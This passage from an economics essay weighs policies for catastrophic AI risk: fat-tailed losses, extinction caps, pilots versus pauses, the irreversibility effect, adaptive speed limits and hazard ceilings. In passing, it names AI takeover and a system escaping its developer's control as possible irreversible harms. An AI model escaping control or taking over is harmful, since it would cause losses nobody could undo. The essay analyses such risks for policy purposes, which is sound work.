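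Evidence from a full climate model falls between the two positions. *High Impact, Low Probability* (2011) put fat-tailed distributions into such a model and found that welfare estimates depended strongly on the tails, but that the choice of discount rate could still matter. Nordhaus later concluded, in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), that no universal rule determines when ordinary cost-benefit analysis applies.

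### Is extinction a cap?

If only people alive today count, human extinction sets an upper limit on losses, because nobody can lose more than the rest of their life. Jones values that at about 120 years of consumption. The loss from extinction is then large but finite, so we can calculate what avoiding a given chance of it is worth without assuming a fat tail.

If future people count, the cap depends on how many of them there would have been. If other dangers have a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity each year, its expected future is 1,000 years. If that chance is 0.001 percent, the expected future is 100,000 years, and extinction is a hundred times as great a loss, provided every future year counts equally. Under the simple rule with k = 0.2, that difference alone adds 23 percent of a year's income to the budget. Extinction is still the largest possible loss, but its size depends on an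 annual risk that is very hard to estimate.

Either version of the cap also assumes that nothing is worse than extinction. In Weitzman's model, consumption at or below the floor has the same value as death. Nordhaus includes "robotic enslavement" in a list of possible tail events, and people might reasonably consider such a future worse than death. If such outcomes are possible, extinction is not the largest possible loss.

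### From climate change to AI

Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen possible catastrophes comparable to climate change. He considered them less worrying, but admitted that this was little more than intuition. His ranking is less useful than his method, which was to compare how well past records or general principles limit the likely damage. Astronomers have data on asteroids' orbits and past collisions. For genetically modified crops, he argued that countless mutations have already undergone natural selection, so a crop bred for human purposes is unlikely to overrun wild plants. Climate change has neither a comparable record nor a principle that limits the damage. Advanced AI seems similar to climate change in this respect, since nobody has seen an earlier case of machines more capable than people.

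A lack of knowledge is consistent with a fat tail but doesn't show that one exists. In the climate case, a physical mechanism can also produce one. Warming sets off changes that cause further warming, so doubling the carbon dioxide in the air eventually raises the temperature by about 1.2/(1 − g) °C, where g is the strength of the feedback. Increasing g by 0.067 raises the warming from 3.0 °C to 3.6 °C if g starts at 0.6, but from 10 °C to 22.6 °C if it starts at 0.88. Thin-tailed uncertainty about g can therefore produce a fat tail in temperature. AI systems that help to build better AI systems might create a similar feedback in the speed of progress, but linking faster progress to greater harm would require separate evidence.

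Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, proposes a mechanism specific to AI, in which some quantity, such as computing power or how independently a system acts, varies at random around a critical threshold. The system stays in a safe state, with zero loss, until the quantity crosses the threshold. The safe state then disappears and the system jumps to a very different one, where the loss can be large. Perrier argues that the chance of an extreme loss is close to the chance of crossing the threshold, and that the losses follow a Pareto-like law. If so, developers could limit extreme losses by keeping the quantity well below the threshold.

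The model uses no data, and its two conclusions rest on conflicting assumptions. The chance of an extreme loss matches the chance of crossing the threshold only if the loss is enormous just beyond it. But in the main example, the loss grows with the distance past the threshold, so an extreme loss requires going far beyond it. The losses then have a fat tail only if the quantity has one. Computing power has physical and financial limits, so the fat tail is an assumption of the model and isn't evidence about AI. The advice to stay away from a dangerous threshold is still sensible if anyone can find the threshold.

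A separate reason to act early is that some harm can't be undone. Weitzman cites estimates that about 35 percent of the carbon dioxide people add to the air is still there after a hundred years, and 20 percent after a thousand, so if the world discovers late that the climate is heading for disaster, it may be unable to prevent it. Whether harm from AI can be undone depends on the case. A company can quickly switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, but it can't recall one that it has published or that somebody has stolen, and after a successful takeover by AI nobody could correct anything. The case for early spending is strongest for harms that can't be undone. But Weitzman also notes that large investments in prevention may turn out to be unnecessary and can't be recovered.

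Spending on AI safety also competes with spending to prevent other catastrophes. Conte and Kelly describe a calculation by Martin and Pindyck in which five out of seven possible catastrophes were worth averting. The risk of one catastrophe can raise the value of preventing another, because people who expect to be poorer place more value on protecting what they have. It can also lower that value, because they would have less to lose. An AI safety budget set without considering other dangers may therefore be too high or too low.

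### Can policy use extinction probabilities?

Once the loss from extinction is treated as finite, the argument for insurance depends mostly on how probable extinction is. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object that nobody can estimate this probability well enough. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire by counting fires in similar houses, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact by calculating orbits. There is no such record of human extinction by AI, and no established theory for calculating its probability, so any stated probability is a personal judgement. Forecasters can't show that they are good at predicting it, because it has never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible.

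The range of published estimates supports the objection. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent, with Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. In Field's survey of 111 AI experts, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 percent thought that people generally overstate such risks. Only about one in ten of those invited took part, so the percentages may not represent the whole field. They do suggest that experts can agree that a danger deserves attention while disagreeing about how large it is.

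The main reply is that a government that spends nothing because the risk estimates are unreliable acts as if the lowest of them were correct. Under the simple rule with k = 0.2 and a loss of 120 years' consumption, spending nothing is right only if the risk is below 0.042 percent, and spending 1 percent of a year's income is right if the risk is 0.05 percent. Weitzman similarly criticizes economists who treat small, imprecise probabilities as exactly zero.

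This reply is sound, but a budget alone doesn't show what a government believes about the risk. With a k of 0.005, spending nothing is right even at a risk of 1 percent, so a government might spend nothing because it doubts that safety work is effective. The reply also doesn't make any estimate more accurate. If a funder gives a 10 percent weight to a forecaster who says 50 percent and a 90 percent weight to one who says 0.01 percent, the average is about 5 percent, and almost all of it comes from the less trusted forecaster. Halving that forecaster's weight nearly halves the average, and the funder has little basis for choosing either weight.

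How much a disagreement about the risk of extinction matters depends on the cost of the policy. Suppose that a testing programme costs 0.1 percent of a year's income and removes a tenth of the risk. If extinction is counted as a loss of 120 years' consumption, the programme is worthwhile when the risk is above 0.0083 percent, or about one in 12,000. Two people who put the risk at 0.01 percent and 10 percent should both support it, so the government can adopt it without settling their dispute. A pause that costs 10 percent of a year's income for the same reduction is worthwhile only if the risk is above 0.83 percent. The same two people should disagree about the pause, so the government has to side with one of them when it decides whether to order it.

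## Slowing down to learn, or learning by use

People might learn something during a pause, which is left out if we compare only the harm a pause does with the danger it removes. If research continues while deployment stops, a government will know more by the end of the pause and can still allow or forbid the technology. Many developers think deployment has to come first, because a product's dangers show up only when people use it. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who accepts that the risks are real but believes that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn".

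### One decision over two periods

Suppose that deploying an AI system brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods. There is a 10 percent chance that the system is dangerous, and in that case deploying it, even for one period, causes a loss of 15 that nobody can undo. Future benefits count as much as present ones. Deploying now is worth

2 − 0.1 × 15 = 0.5,

so a developer who had to decide once and for all should deploy.

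Suppose that a period of research would reveal whether the system is dangerous. A developer who waits gives up the first period's benefit, then deploys the system if it is safe and abandons it if it isn't. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 1, or 0.9, which makes it the better choice even though deploying immediately has a positive expected value.

The difference comes from option value. A developer who waited and learned nothing would not deploy in the second period, because deployment would be worth 1 − 1.5, or −0.5. The whole 0.9 is therefore the value of being able to act on the research. Deploying now gives up that option, so it is the right choice only if it is worth more than 0.9.

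Even with perfect research, waiting is better than deploying now only if the chance of danger, p, is above 1/14, or about 7 percent, because deploying now is worth 2 − 15p and waiting is worth 1 − p. Imperfect research makes waiting less attractive. Suppose p is 10 percent and the research never raises a false alarm but sometimes misses a real danger. Waiting is then better only if the research catches a real danger at least 71 percent of the time. If it catches only 50 percent, waiting is worth 0.2, compared with 0.5 for deploying now.

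The case for waiting also depends on the loss being permanent and coming all at once. Suppose instead that a dangerous system causes a loss of 7.5 in each period of use, and that the developer can withdraw it after the first. If the developer learns between the two periods whether the system is dangerous, deploying now is worth 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 in the first period and 0.9 in the second. The total is 1.15, compared with 0.9 for waiting. This holds whether the developer learns from use or from research that continues alongside it, so a developer who can withdraw the system has no reason to hold it back.

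### The irreversibility effect

Economists call this pattern the irreversibility effect. When people can't reverse a choice, expecting better information soon gives them a reason to be more cautious now. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in 1974 for the development of wild land, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. The decision-makers in their models are cautious even though they don't dislike risk, because they can still build on a wilderness next year if they leave it alone this year, but they can't restore it after building on it.

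These results apply to all-or-nothing choices, or to benefits that rise in proportion to how much people develop. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, found a more general test, which Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) restate in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*. Better information spreads tomorrow's possible beliefs further apart, as when the research in the example turns a belief of 10 percent into either 0 or 100 percent. The test uses a graph of how much better it is to have acted than to have held back, for each belief that somebody might hold tomorrow. If the graph bends downward, spreading the beliefs apart lowers the average advantage of having acted, so the prospect of learning favours caution, while an upward bend raises that average and favours action.

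The two-period example passes the test. As the belief in danger rises, the value of having deployed falls in a straight line, while the value of having waited stops falling at zero because the developer can still refuse to deploy. Subtracting the second value from the first gives a graph that bends downward.

Many decisions about AI are matters of degree, such as how many customers to serve or how much computing power to use, and Epstein's test often gives no clear answer for these. Gollier and colleagues study a product that people consume in two periods and that may turn out to be toxic. Any damage comes in the second period and is proportional to the total consumed, minus what has already decayed. Researchers report their findings before the second period begins. Gollier and colleagues ask whether people should consume less in the first period because they expect this report.

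Two effects pull in opposite directions. Better research lets people adjust their later consumption to the real danger, so they can expect to be better off and can afford to consume more now. But the adjustment also makes their future less predictable, since bad news will force them to cut back sharply, and people who worry about an uncertain future want to prepare for it by consuming less now. Two properties of v, the function that gives the value of consumption in the second period, determine which effect is stronger:

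absolute risk aversion A = −v″/v′, and absolute prudence P = −v‴/v″.

Risk aversion (A) measures how much people dislike a gamble, and prudence (P) measures how much more they save when their future becomes less certain. Expecting to learn justifies more precaution now only if prudence is at least twice risk aversion (P ≥ 2A).

If an extra unit of consumption is worth c^(−η), as in Weitzman's work on climate change, then A is η/c and P is (η + 1)/c. The condition becomes η ≤ 1, which fails for the common choice of η = 2, so the prospect of better research is a reason to consume more now. The high risk aversion that strengthens the case for early insurance can therefore weaken the case for slowing down to learn. Gollier and colleagues report that estimates of η range from 0.1 to 100, so the data don't determine which way the effect goes.

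The condition is also sufficient for a family of functions that includes c^(−η), for small risks, and for risks with only two possible outcomes. Outside these cases, a preference that favours precaution for one risk can favour the opposite for another. In a numerical example with η = 0.5, Gollier and colleagues compare a useless report with one that makes one of two equally likely outcomes 70 percent probable. The better report lowers the best first-period consumption from 10 to 4. If people also can't remove any of the accumulated poison, the best consumption falls below 2. With η = 2, better reports raise consumption when people can reverse the accumulation, but when they can't, better reports lower it at some levels of accuracy and raise it at others.

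Precaution can be irreversible too. Gollier and colleagues cite the economist Charles Kolstad, who observed that a country that has invested in pollution control can't quickly undo the investment if the pollution turns out to be fairly harmless. The prospect of learning is then a reason to delay the spending. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. The theory supports waiting most clearly when a step is hard to divide into smaller ones and hard to reverse, such as publishing a powerful model for anyone to download.

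### Adoption one sector at a time

An economy can adopt a technology one sector at a time. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one whose productivity grows faster. There may be a disaster, a date on which everyone discovers that the new technology does serious harm. Sectors still using the old technology on that date keep it. Some of those that have switched can't switch back, and they suffer damage from then on.

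People learn only through the passage of time. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a constant rate λ, so after t quiet years the odds that one is coming have fallen by a factor of e^(−λt). A sector should adopt the new technology once

extra output today > μ × λ × η × (loss if the sector is trapped),

where μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming and η is now the chance that a sector can't switch back. The loss includes the output that the old technology would have produced and the lasting damage, net of what the new technology still produces.

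In their illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 percent belief in a coming disaster and an average wait of 20 years if there is one. Half of the sectors that adopt can't switch back, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2 percent a year and the new one by either 2.6 or 3.8 percent, starting from the same level. Full adoption takes about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one. Working through their formula gives the path in between:

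| Years without a disaster | Belief that one is coming | Sectors using the new technology, growth of 2.6% | Sectors using it, growth of 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. The faster-growing technology comes into use sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, because it is soon much better than the old one, but it then spreads more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that after a certain date, faster growth always means less adoption.

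They give two reasons. First, they assume that a more productive technology does more damage when it goes wrong, with the damage growing at the same rate as productivity. Second, faster growth makes the distant future more important relative to the present, so the loss from a short delay is small by comparison. With a discount rate of 4 percent, damage that lasts forever and grows by 2.6 percent a year has a present value of 71 times its first year's amount. At 3.8 percent growth, its present value is 500 times the first year's amount.

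That comparison depends on the damage never ending. If people found a way to end it after fifty years, the two figures would be 36 and 48, and most of the difference would disappear. The result also weakens if the technology still does more good than harm after the disaster, and Acemoglu and Lensman show that faster growth can then mean more adoption. If people can eventually repair the harm, rapid progress is a much weaker reason for delay in their model.

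They also find that companies left to themselves adopt too early, because they bear only part of the damage. Companies may even adopt in the wrong order, since the uses that harm society most aren't always those that harm the adopting company most. A separate tax for each sector could correct this, but regulators rarely know enough to set the rates. As a simpler policy, they suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a fixed date and leaving the other sectors free to choose.

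The model's weakest point is its treatment of how people learn. With growth of 2.6 percent, nobody uses the new technology for the first 18 years, yet the probability people assign to a coming disaster falls from 20 to 9 percent. All the evidence behind that fall would have to come from laboratory research and small-scale misuse. Acemoglu and Lensman say they made learning independent of use mostly for simplicity, and that early adoption might speed up learning in practice.

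### When only use can teach

If waiting teaches nothing, the developer in the two-period example seems to have a choice between 0.5 from deploying and zero from doing nothing. A pilot may do better than both. Suppose the developer first deploys the system to a tenth of its users, which brings a tenth of the benefit and, if the system is dangerous, a tenth of the loss. If the pilot reveals the truth and the developer can stop there, the plan is worth

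0.1 − 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 = 0.85.

This is nearly as much as waiting for perfect research. The calculation assumes only that the harm doesn't spread beyond the pilot's users, not that anyone can repair it.

If a dangerous system can cause the whole loss from inside the pilot, the plan is worth 0.1 − 1.5 + 0.9, or −0.5. That is worse than either doing nothing or deploying to everyone, because the developer takes the full risk for a tenth of the first period's benefit. A pilot that often misses the danger is little help either. If the developer deploys fully whenever the pilot finds nothing, the pilot has to catch a real danger at least 72 percent of the time to beat immediate full deployment.

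Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, builds a model in which information comes only from use. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering the harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI. A pilot covering a tenth of the economy would miss the harm nine times in ten, and finding nothing would lower a 10 percent estimate of the chance that AI is harmful only to 9.1 percent. When adoption is reversible, the best choice in this model is to adopt fully or not at all.

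With a benefit of 1 and possible damage of 7.5 per period, a planner who can't learn should adopt if the chance of harm is below 13 percent. A planner who learns from full adoption, and can reverse it, should adopt if the chance is below 24 percent, accepting an expected loss in the first period in order to learn. The formula in Gans's published draft would put this limit at 31 percent, but the formula doesn't follow from the draft's payoffs, which give an expected loss of 0.55 when the chance of harm is 30 percent.

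When nobody can reverse adoption, learning by use moderates both optimists and pessimists. Gans's payoffs imply that a planner who puts the chance of harm at 10 percent, and who would adopt fully if there were nothing to learn, should start with about 69 percent of the economy. A planner at 15 percent, who would otherwise adopt nothing, should start with about 44 percent. Gans compares this with what he calls lab learning, in which research finds the harm without any adoption, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model:

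| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By use | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists faster |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists don't change |

Each entry shows how the prospect of learning changes adoption in the first period. An optimist is someone who would adopt AI if no further information were coming. The prospect of laboratory results never speeds up adoption, and slows it only when adoption is irreversible. The case for a pause therefore depends on research being able to find the danger without widespread use, and on deployment being hard to reverse.

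Gans expects laboratory testing to work where a product behaves the same way inside and outside the laboratory, as drugs and building materials mostly do. He is less hopeful where people change their behaviour in response. In schools, AI that writes essays may discourage students at first but later serve as a personal tutor, so an early test could delay something useful. A new social media algorithm might seem harmless in a short trial but have broader effects on behaviour once everyone uses it. A small pilot, covering say a tenth of users, would also miss any harm that appears only when most people use the system.

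The two-period example leaves out a drawback of delay. The prospect of regulation may discourage work on safer designs as well as other work. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo on medical implants, where patenting fell by 35 percent after it became possible that product liability would be extended.

### Tests on a limited number of users

In Gans's model, each additional user is as informative as the last. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the first few users teach the most. The probability that a test produces information is

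(m/κ)^α,

where m is the number of people in the test, κ is the number that guarantees a result, and α is below 1. If α is 0.5 and κ is 10,000, a test with 100 people has a 10 percent chance of producing information and a test with 2,500 has a 50 percent chance. A small test is therefore always worthwhile when a system is too risky for general release, as long as setting up the test costs nothing and the result might change the decision.

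The developer in their model also wants to test, but with too many people, because it ignores most of the harm to everyone else and tends to be more optimistic than the regulator. Making developers pay for the harm they cause works if they and the regulator hold the same beliefs, but fails if developers are too optimistic, because they don't expect to pay much. A tax based on what developers say they believe also fails, since they could lower it by pretending to be more worried than they are.

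Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend that the regulator limit how many people may use a risky system at first, then approve or withdraw it according to the results. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. In an earlier version, a discussion paper for the Centre for Economic Policy Research, they found that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing was enough, and that compulsory testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome. Testing is part of the recommended policy in both versions, so only the advantage of approval over liability depends on details of the model.

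They give the real example of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, which they describe as a way to learn about risks before wider deployment. It shows that a developer will sometimes limit a release without a regulator's order. The developer may still have chosen the wrong number of users, and their model predicts that it would choose too many.

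Their treatment of irreversible releases is less convincing. They say that if the developer can't withdraw a system, the regulator should allow it when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm and forbid it otherwise. In the two-period example, a regulator following this rule would approve full deployment at 0.5 and miss the pilot at 0.85, which is worthwhile even though nobody can undo its harm. The rule is right only if a release to a few people commits everyone else. Their tests also depend on how many people take part but not for how long, so a regulator can't use the model to decide how long to wait for harms that develop slowly.

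A limit on users can also change over time. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, Koh and Sanguanmoo favour this when a regulator is unsure how companies learn.

### Preparing for harm

Another way to make early use safer is to reduce the damage when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that estimates of extinction risk can guide policy, argue for this in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adapt slowly even when inventions come quickly. Since they don't think anyone can predict which dangers will be serious, they want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it. This includes requiring developers to report incidents, protecting whistleblowers, and giving defenders AI tools, for example to find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit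 them. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few companies, because everyone would then depend on those companies' safeguards.

Resilience can reverse the decision in the two-period example. With a possible loss of 15, deploying now is worth 0.5 and waiting for perfect research is worth 0.9, so waiting is better. Deploying now becomes better if preparation lowers the possible loss below 11. If preparation lowers it to 8, deploying now is worth 1.2, which is 0.3 more than waiting, so the preparation is worth paying for if it costs less than 0.3.

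But resilience also changes the value of learning. Gans points out that when people learn by using AI and can reverse adoption, reducing the damage gives them less reason to adopt early for the information. When they learn in the laboratory and can't reverse adoption, reducing the damage allows them to adopt sooner. He also warns that society needs safer alternatives to switch to. In nuclear power, military needs shaped the early choice of reactor designs, and later developers found it hard to switch to others. He therefore favours public funding for several kinds of AI, even if one dominates the market.

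The argument for resilience is strong for fraud, cyberattacks and bad advice, which harm some people but leave others able to respond. It is weak for a disaster that destroys the institutions that would respond, or that happens too quickly for them to act. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such disasters unlikely partly because they expect AI to spread slowly. Someone who expects sudden changes should put less trust in resilience, even if they agree about everything else.

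### What divides the two views

People on both sides could accept all these calculations. They disagree about which version of the example describes AI, and the answer probably varies with the kind of harm.

One disagreement is about where information comes from. Without releasing a model, a developer can test whether it gives useful help with a weapon, but can't find out how millions of students will change their study habits. Research also has to be very reliable to replace a good pilot. In the example, it would have to catch a real danger 96 percent of the time to match a pilot that reveals the truth and contains the harm. Holding a system back may also leave the developer with less evidence about it.

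People also disagree about whether harm grows with scale. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice does roughly a tenth as much harm with a tenth of the users, but a system that escapes its developer's control, or helps one person start an epidemic, could do all its harm during a pilot. If a developer thinks there is a chance r that a dangerous system could do this, the one-tenth pilot is worth 0.85 − 1.35r. It beats full deployment if r is below 26 percent, and it beats doing nothing if r is below 63 percent. So even a developer with serious doubts about containment may find a pilot worthwhile if the loss is no larger than 15. If the loss is 150, full deployment is worth −13, and the pilot is worse than doing nothing whatever the value of r.

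Whether anyone can undo a deployment depends on social as well as technical factors. Even where a company could switch off its model, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools may be unable to give up AI even if it clearly harms learning. A developer can't publish a model to only a tenth of the world as a pilot, so it has to test the model before publishing it.

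## The case for fixing the response in advance

Pauses and pilots help only if somebody acts on what they reveal. A decision-maker can choose in advance which findings will lead to which limits. This is attractive because developers know more about their systems than regulators do, and because people who promised to act on bad news may not want to once it arrives.

### Why a promise is hard to keep

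Suppose a regulator announces that it will suspend any AI product that fails a safety test. A year of the product's services is worth 4 to the public, and a product that fails the test does 3.5 of harm in that year. Without safety work, half of all products would fail. Safety work costs 0.5 and lowers the share to one in ten. A suspension costs the developer 2.

If developers believe the threat of suspension, the safety work saves them 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 on average, so they do it, and the public can expect 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. But once a product has failed, allowing it is worth 4 − 3.5 = 0.5 and suspending it is worth nothing, so the regulator is tempted to make an exception. Developers who foresee the exception skip the safety work, and the public gets only 2.25 on average. The regulator therefore does better by committing to suspend failed products, even though it will regret the rule each time it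 has to apply it. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent, because the policymaker no longer wants to follow it when the moment comes.

The regulator also depends on developers for much of the evidence. In the summer of 2026, internal tests at OpenAI gave the first signs that its Astra model might be dangerous in the wrong hands. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that a regulator would find it very hard to tell a company's safety research from its capability research, because most research probably mixes the two.

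### A cap that follows the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo address both problems in one model. A technology is either good or bad, and in each period a firm chooses how far to scale it up, but can never scale it back down. Scaling up and waiting both produce information, and the firm learns everything the regulator learns and perhaps more. If v is the technology's value to society, the firm's payoff is g(v), where g rises with v and never becomes less steep. This covers firms that are more willing to gamble than society is, such as one that keeps all the gains but pays for only half the harm, or one that profits disproportionately from success.

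An adaptive speed limit caps how far the firm may scale up by each date. The firm pays nothing below the cap and may not exceed it. The regulator adjusts the cap as public evidence arrives. For example, it might set the cap at 10 percent of potential users this month, then raise it to 40 percent next month if nothing goes wrong or leave it unchanged if something does.

The right cap is the best path the regulator could choose if it ran the technology itself using only public information. The first theorem is that, under this cap, society does at least as well on average as it would under the regulator's direct control, whatever the firm privately knows and however much of the harm it ignores. No rule can guarantee more, because the firm may know nothing beyond the public information, in which case no one can do better than direct control.

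The result depends on why firms hold back. Suppose full deployment is worth 1 to society if a system is safe and −7.5 if it is dangerous. If the chance of danger is p, society gains 1 − 8.5p on average, and a firm that pays for half the harm gains 1 − 4.75p. Society therefore wants deployment only if p is below 12 percent, while the firm wants it as long as p is below 21 percent. So when the firm's own tests persuade it to stop, society has an even stronger reason to stop.

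If the public evidence puts the danger at 10 percent, the cap allows full deployment, which is worth 0.15 to society. Suppose the firm can first run a private test that will move the estimate to either 0 or 30 percent. It then deploys only after the good result, which comes two times in three, and society's average gain rises to 0.67. If the test can only move the estimate to 5 or 15 percent, the firm deploys either way and society still gets 0.15. Under the cap, private knowledge can help society but can't hurt it. This also holds over time, because a firm that stays below the cap to keep the option of stopping later does so for a reason that society shares.

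Despite this guarantee, the cap can block a system that the firm knows is safe. This happens when the danger estimated from public evidence is 15 percent, because the cap is then zero and society gains nothing. A tax of 0.44 on deployment would work better with this firm, which would then deploy whenever its own estimate of the danger was below 12 percent. But a firm that pays for only a tenth of the harm would deploy under the same tax at 30 percent, where society's expected loss is 1.55. The cap is the safer choice for a regulator who doesn't know how much of the harm a firm takes into account.

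The theorem's worst case concerns only the firm. The regulator must still estimate how likely the technology is to be bad and how much damage it would do, so it can't avoid the disputes over extinction probabilities when it chooses the cap.

### Why the cap needs no promise

The second theorem is that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that offers the full guarantee. A rule is time-consistent if, after any sequence of events, even one that the rule should have prevented, the regulator has no replacement rule that does at least as well with every possible firm and better with some.

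Koh and Sanguanmoo describe three ways a rule can fail. A firm may speed up or stop early to influence the rule it will face next. The regulator may learn that the kinds of firm that justified the original rule don't exist. Or the regulator may no longer have reason to follow through once the technology has spread.

Only the plain cap passes. A rule with the same cap but a fee that shrinks as the firm expands would fail, because the fee pushes the firm to expand even when its own tests make it hesitate. That hesitation is useful to society, so the regulator would later want to remove the incentive, which a cap without payments doesn't create.

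So the regulator doesn't need any power to bind itself, because the cap at each date is the level it would choose anyway on the evidence so far. This is true only because the model leaves out the main purpose of the threat in the suspension example, which was to make developers do safety work beforehand. A regulator who always did what seemed best at the time would let the failed products through. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model to a bad technology that may become good, for instance because researchers find a fix, and both theorems still hold. But in that extension, the firm's spending on safety doesn't make a fix more likely.

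Several of the model's other assumptions are doubtful for AI. It assumes that a bad technology does harm at every scale, which excludes a system that helps a thousand users but damages society once everyone has it. It also assumes that nobody can reverse expansion, so bad news can only stop further growth. The cap would be too strict for a system that its developer could withdraw. Finally, the model assumes that a firm holds back only because of danger. If a firm kept a safe system off the market for commercial reasons, society could end up worse off than under direct control.

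Finally, the regulator sees exactly how far the firm has scaled up and can always enforce the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how anyone would monitor them. They also think the world may still be some distance from needing any such policy for AI.

### A ceiling on danger and a deadline for delay

Gan studies a different problem, in which a regulator knows how dangerous each level of capability would be without protection but doesn't know how well safety research works. Before finding out, the regulator promises to keep the monthly hazard of catastrophe below a ceiling and not to delay any capability milestone by more than a year compared with development at full speed. The one-year limit represents the developer's lead over a rival.

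Let F be capability, which runs from 0, for AI that fully automates software engineering, to 1, for AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The hazard is

[A(F) + B(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

A is the monthly hazard from having a model of that capability in use, B is the hazard from each unit of capability gained, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the total hazard. Knowledge gained from today's models also reduces the hazard from later ones.

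The ceiling in Gan's scenario is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. For the final model, A is 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. To bring it under the ceiling, S has to reach ln 57, or about 4.05. If a developer puts all of its computing power into safety research, S grows by 0.236a a month, where a is the productivity of safety research relative to Gan's central value. Reaching 4.05 therefore takes at least 17.2/a months. Development at full speed takes 18 months and the deadline allows 12 more, so both promises can hold only if

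17.2/a ≤ 30, which means a ≥ 0.57.

At half the central productivity, the safety research alone would take 34 months. If the regulator can't exclude that possibility, no rule can guarantee both promises. If productivity could be arbitrarily close to zero, no useful ceiling would be compatible with any deadline. To make both promises, the regulator therefore needs a lower bound on productivity, not just an average or a best guess.

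A productivity of 0.57 is necessary but may not be sufficient, because a developer that spends everything on safety never develops anything. Gan shows that a plan called learn-then-replay comes close to the minimum. For a year, the developer puts all of its computing power into safety research and does not advance capability. It then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, exactly a year late. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so the developer has four times as much by then, and work that would have taken half of its computing power takes an eighth. The other seven eighths go to safety research, and customers get nothing until development ends in month 30.

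This plan keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the central value. At exactly that level, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years' services. A regulator with better evidence about productivity can choose a cheaper version of the plan:

| Lowest productivity the regulator can't rule out | Can it guarantee both promises? | Five-year services lost | Risk of catastrophe at that productivity |
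|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | – | – |
| Between 0.57 and 0.69 | Unknown | – | – |
| 0.69 | Yes, with 12 months of learning first | 13% | 8% |
| 1 | Yes, with 7.5 months of learning first | 4.1% | 8% |

Research that measured the productivity of safety work could thus prevent more than two thirds of customers' losses, even if it didn't make any model safer. But the five-year figures understate the early losses under both plans. Over the first two years, customers lose everything under the 12-month plan in the table and about half under the 7.5-month plan.

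The plan also depends on early safety knowledge staying useful. If half of it becomes obsolete as capability rises, learn-then-replay requires productivity above the central value. If later models also make safety research three times as productive, the best time for a year-long pause moves from the start to about month 9, but a pause that late would break this ceiling.

A monthly ceiling on the hazard does not by itself keep the total risk low. A developer whose hazard stayed at the ceiling of 0.0492 for 30 months would face a 77 percent risk of catastrophe, slightly more than the 75 percent at full speed. Learn-then-replay does much better because its hazard is far below the ceiling for most of the period. Gan notes that a limit on the total hazard would control the probability directly.

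A regulator could instead fix the shares of computing power that go to customers, safety research and capability research, which would make the development dates certain but let the risk vary. If safety research turned out to be useless, fixed shares that delay completion by a year would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the developer would spend longer with each dangerous model. Under Gan's ceiling rule, the delay grows when safety research is less productive. It is 25 months if productivity is half the central estimate, and 52 months if it is a quarter.

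If safety research disappointed, a government would therefore be tempted again to break a promise. If it had promised both a ceiling and a one-year deadline, it would have to abandon one of them, and if a rival were catching up, it would face more pressure to abandon the ceiling than the deadline. Keeping the ceiling might not even make the world safer. A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), finds that a domestic ceiling can lower the leading country's own risk while raising the global risk, if the follower keeps racing.

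### Where the figures come from

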